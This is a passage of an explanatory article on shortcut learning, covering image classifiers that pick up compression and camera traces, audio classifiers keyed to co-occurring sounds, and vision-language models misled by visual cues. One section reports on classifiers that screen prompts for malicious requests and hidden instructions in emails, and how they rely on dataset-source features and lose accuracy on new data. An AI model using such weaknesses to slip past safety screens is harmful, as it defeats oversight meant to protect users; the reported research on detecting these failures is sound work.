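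A metal token is visible to anyone who looks for it, but images can also carry traces of their source that nobody would notice. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a game called "name that dataset", in which a classifier has to identify the collection a photograph comes from. Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He returned to it in 2024. Stojnić and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that datasets can be told apart even when their makers had similar aims. When the source is also related to the label, as it is with the hospitals, a classifier can use any trace of the source to predict the label.

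Camera settings may also help a classifier identify a picture's category. Besides compression, Stojnić and colleagues studied about 40 million captioned web pictures whose files recorded the camera settings. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and found that settings differed between them. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, because photographers stand far from a match and use a long lens. Pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time.

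To test whether these links matter, the team trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million pictures. They left the association between topic and camera settings at its original level in one set (0.255 on a scale from 0 to 1), raised it to 0.396 in another and lowered it to 0.166 in the third. Each network then had to match a photograph with another of the same subject taken by a different type of camera, such as a smartphone instead of a digital camera. The wrong options came either from the same type of camera as the original photograph or from a different type. The camera type of the wrong options made more difference to networks trained with the stronger association, so these networks had learned to treat traces of the camera as part of what a picture shows.

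An ordinary ResNet-50 seems to discard some information about an image's compression settings. A probe could read the settings more and more easily through the first three of the network's five blocks of layers, but less easily after that. In a network trained on pictures whose compression strongly predicted their class, the settings kept getting easier to read right through to the end.

Blurring some of the training pictures, changing their colours and turning some grey made a network less sensitive to these traces and raised its accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects from 26.4% to 30.0%. These changes also discourage a network from relying on colour and fine texture, so reduced sensitivity to the traces may explain only part of the improvement.

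Networks trained on pictures from an image generator became about as sensitive to compression as those trained on photographs, even though the generated pictures were all saved with the same settings. The generator had apparently learned to reproduce compression traces along with the objects.

### Laughter and applause

The mathematical argument is not specific to pictures. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, trained sound classifiers to distinguish applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each of these classes in turn, they chose only training clips that also contained a particular second sound, such as laughter for applause, and kept that sound out of the clips for the other four classes. The two sounds occurred together naturally in real recordings.

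Each classifier was tested on clips with and without the accompanying sound. Each score is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier classified correctly, so guessing would give 0.5.

| Target | Accompanying sound | Tested with it | Tested without it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 |
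| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 |

Four of the five pairs produced a shortcut. The liquid classifier did little better than guessing when nobody was speaking, while one trained on clips without speech scored 0.829 on the same test. The dog was the exception, possibly because barking is so easy to recognise that a ticking clock adds little, though the experiment didn't test this.

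The researchers also tried to find the shortcuts automatically. Their program silences short stretches of each clip to see which ones affect the classifier's answer, has six audio-language models describe the important stretches, and looks for recurring descriptions. It named laughter and both kinds of speech, but described the wind only as a "continuous sound". For a classifier trained on applause without laughter, the program also found "crowd noise", which nobody had planted. Of the 30 applause clips examined, 21 had labels related to crowds. Whether crowd noise is a shortcut for applause or part of it depends on what the classifier is for, as with the road for a car.

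### Prompts that give away their source

Companies use classifiers to screen the prompts that people and programs send to language models. A malicious prompt might ask for help with a crime, or hide instructions in an email the model is asked to summarise. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained such classifiers on language models' internal activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets.

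When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912, and with three other language models it fell by between 8 and 16.5 points. This is the same kind of test as testing a pneumonia detector at a new hospital.

A classifier using features from a sparse autoencoder correctly identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets each contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of those was enough to determine the label.

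To find features that depended on a particular dataset, Fomin compared their weights before and after leaving datasets out:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the classifier trained on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. If a weight of 2.0 falls to 0.4 when one dataset is left out, $r_j$ is at most 0.2. Fomin counted features with $r_j$ below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the threshold. For Llama, it is 14% at a threshold of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

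Fomin doesn't attribute the drop in accuracy to these features. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Attempts to remove more of the information about the source made the classifier slightly worse on new datasets. The directions that identify a dataset partly overlap with those that identify an attack, so it may not be possible to separate the shortcut cleanly from the core feature here.

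### Counting mistakes instead of cases

People know about the horse tag and the metal token because someone looked for a shortcut and found one. A classifier found to use the right features would rarely get its own paper, so published cases can't show what share of classifiers use shortcuts. Published cases also miss shortcuts that nobody can see or that also work in the test data, which makes shortcuts look rarer than they are. The ImageNet surveys avoid the bias towards publishing shortcuts by covering every class, but they cover only one dataset.

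In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, a model that answers questions about pictures, 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing tests. It got 11,225 wrong. The researchers then asked GPT-4o which of these mistakes might come from a misleading cue, and it proposed 1,717. Human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.

For each of those, the team generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it. If a model had wrongly answered that it was raining because someone held an umbrella, for example, both sets would show sunny weather, but only one would have umbrellas. In 124 cases, or about 1% of GPT-4o's mistakes, at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue.

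The true share is probably higher, since people reviewed only the mistakes that GPT-4o proposed. The count also leaves out every question that a shortcut helped the model answer correctly. But a few cases may have passed by chance, because each set had only ten pictures and there were three models to choose from. The 1% can't be compared directly with the 357 ImageNet classes, because a class can have a shortcut that rarely causes a mistake.

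Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models from 2025 and earlier on the 124 original questions. None scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The 124 questions were ones GPT-4o had already got wrong, which makes them hard for similar models too. On the generated pictures with the cue, where this selection matters less, the best score was 51.5%.

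Further training on such pictures raised the accuracy of one small model, Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, to 78.4% on original questions with cues that were not in that training, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points. Someone holding an umbrella is usually standing in the rain, so a model that learns to ignore the umbrella loses useful evidence.
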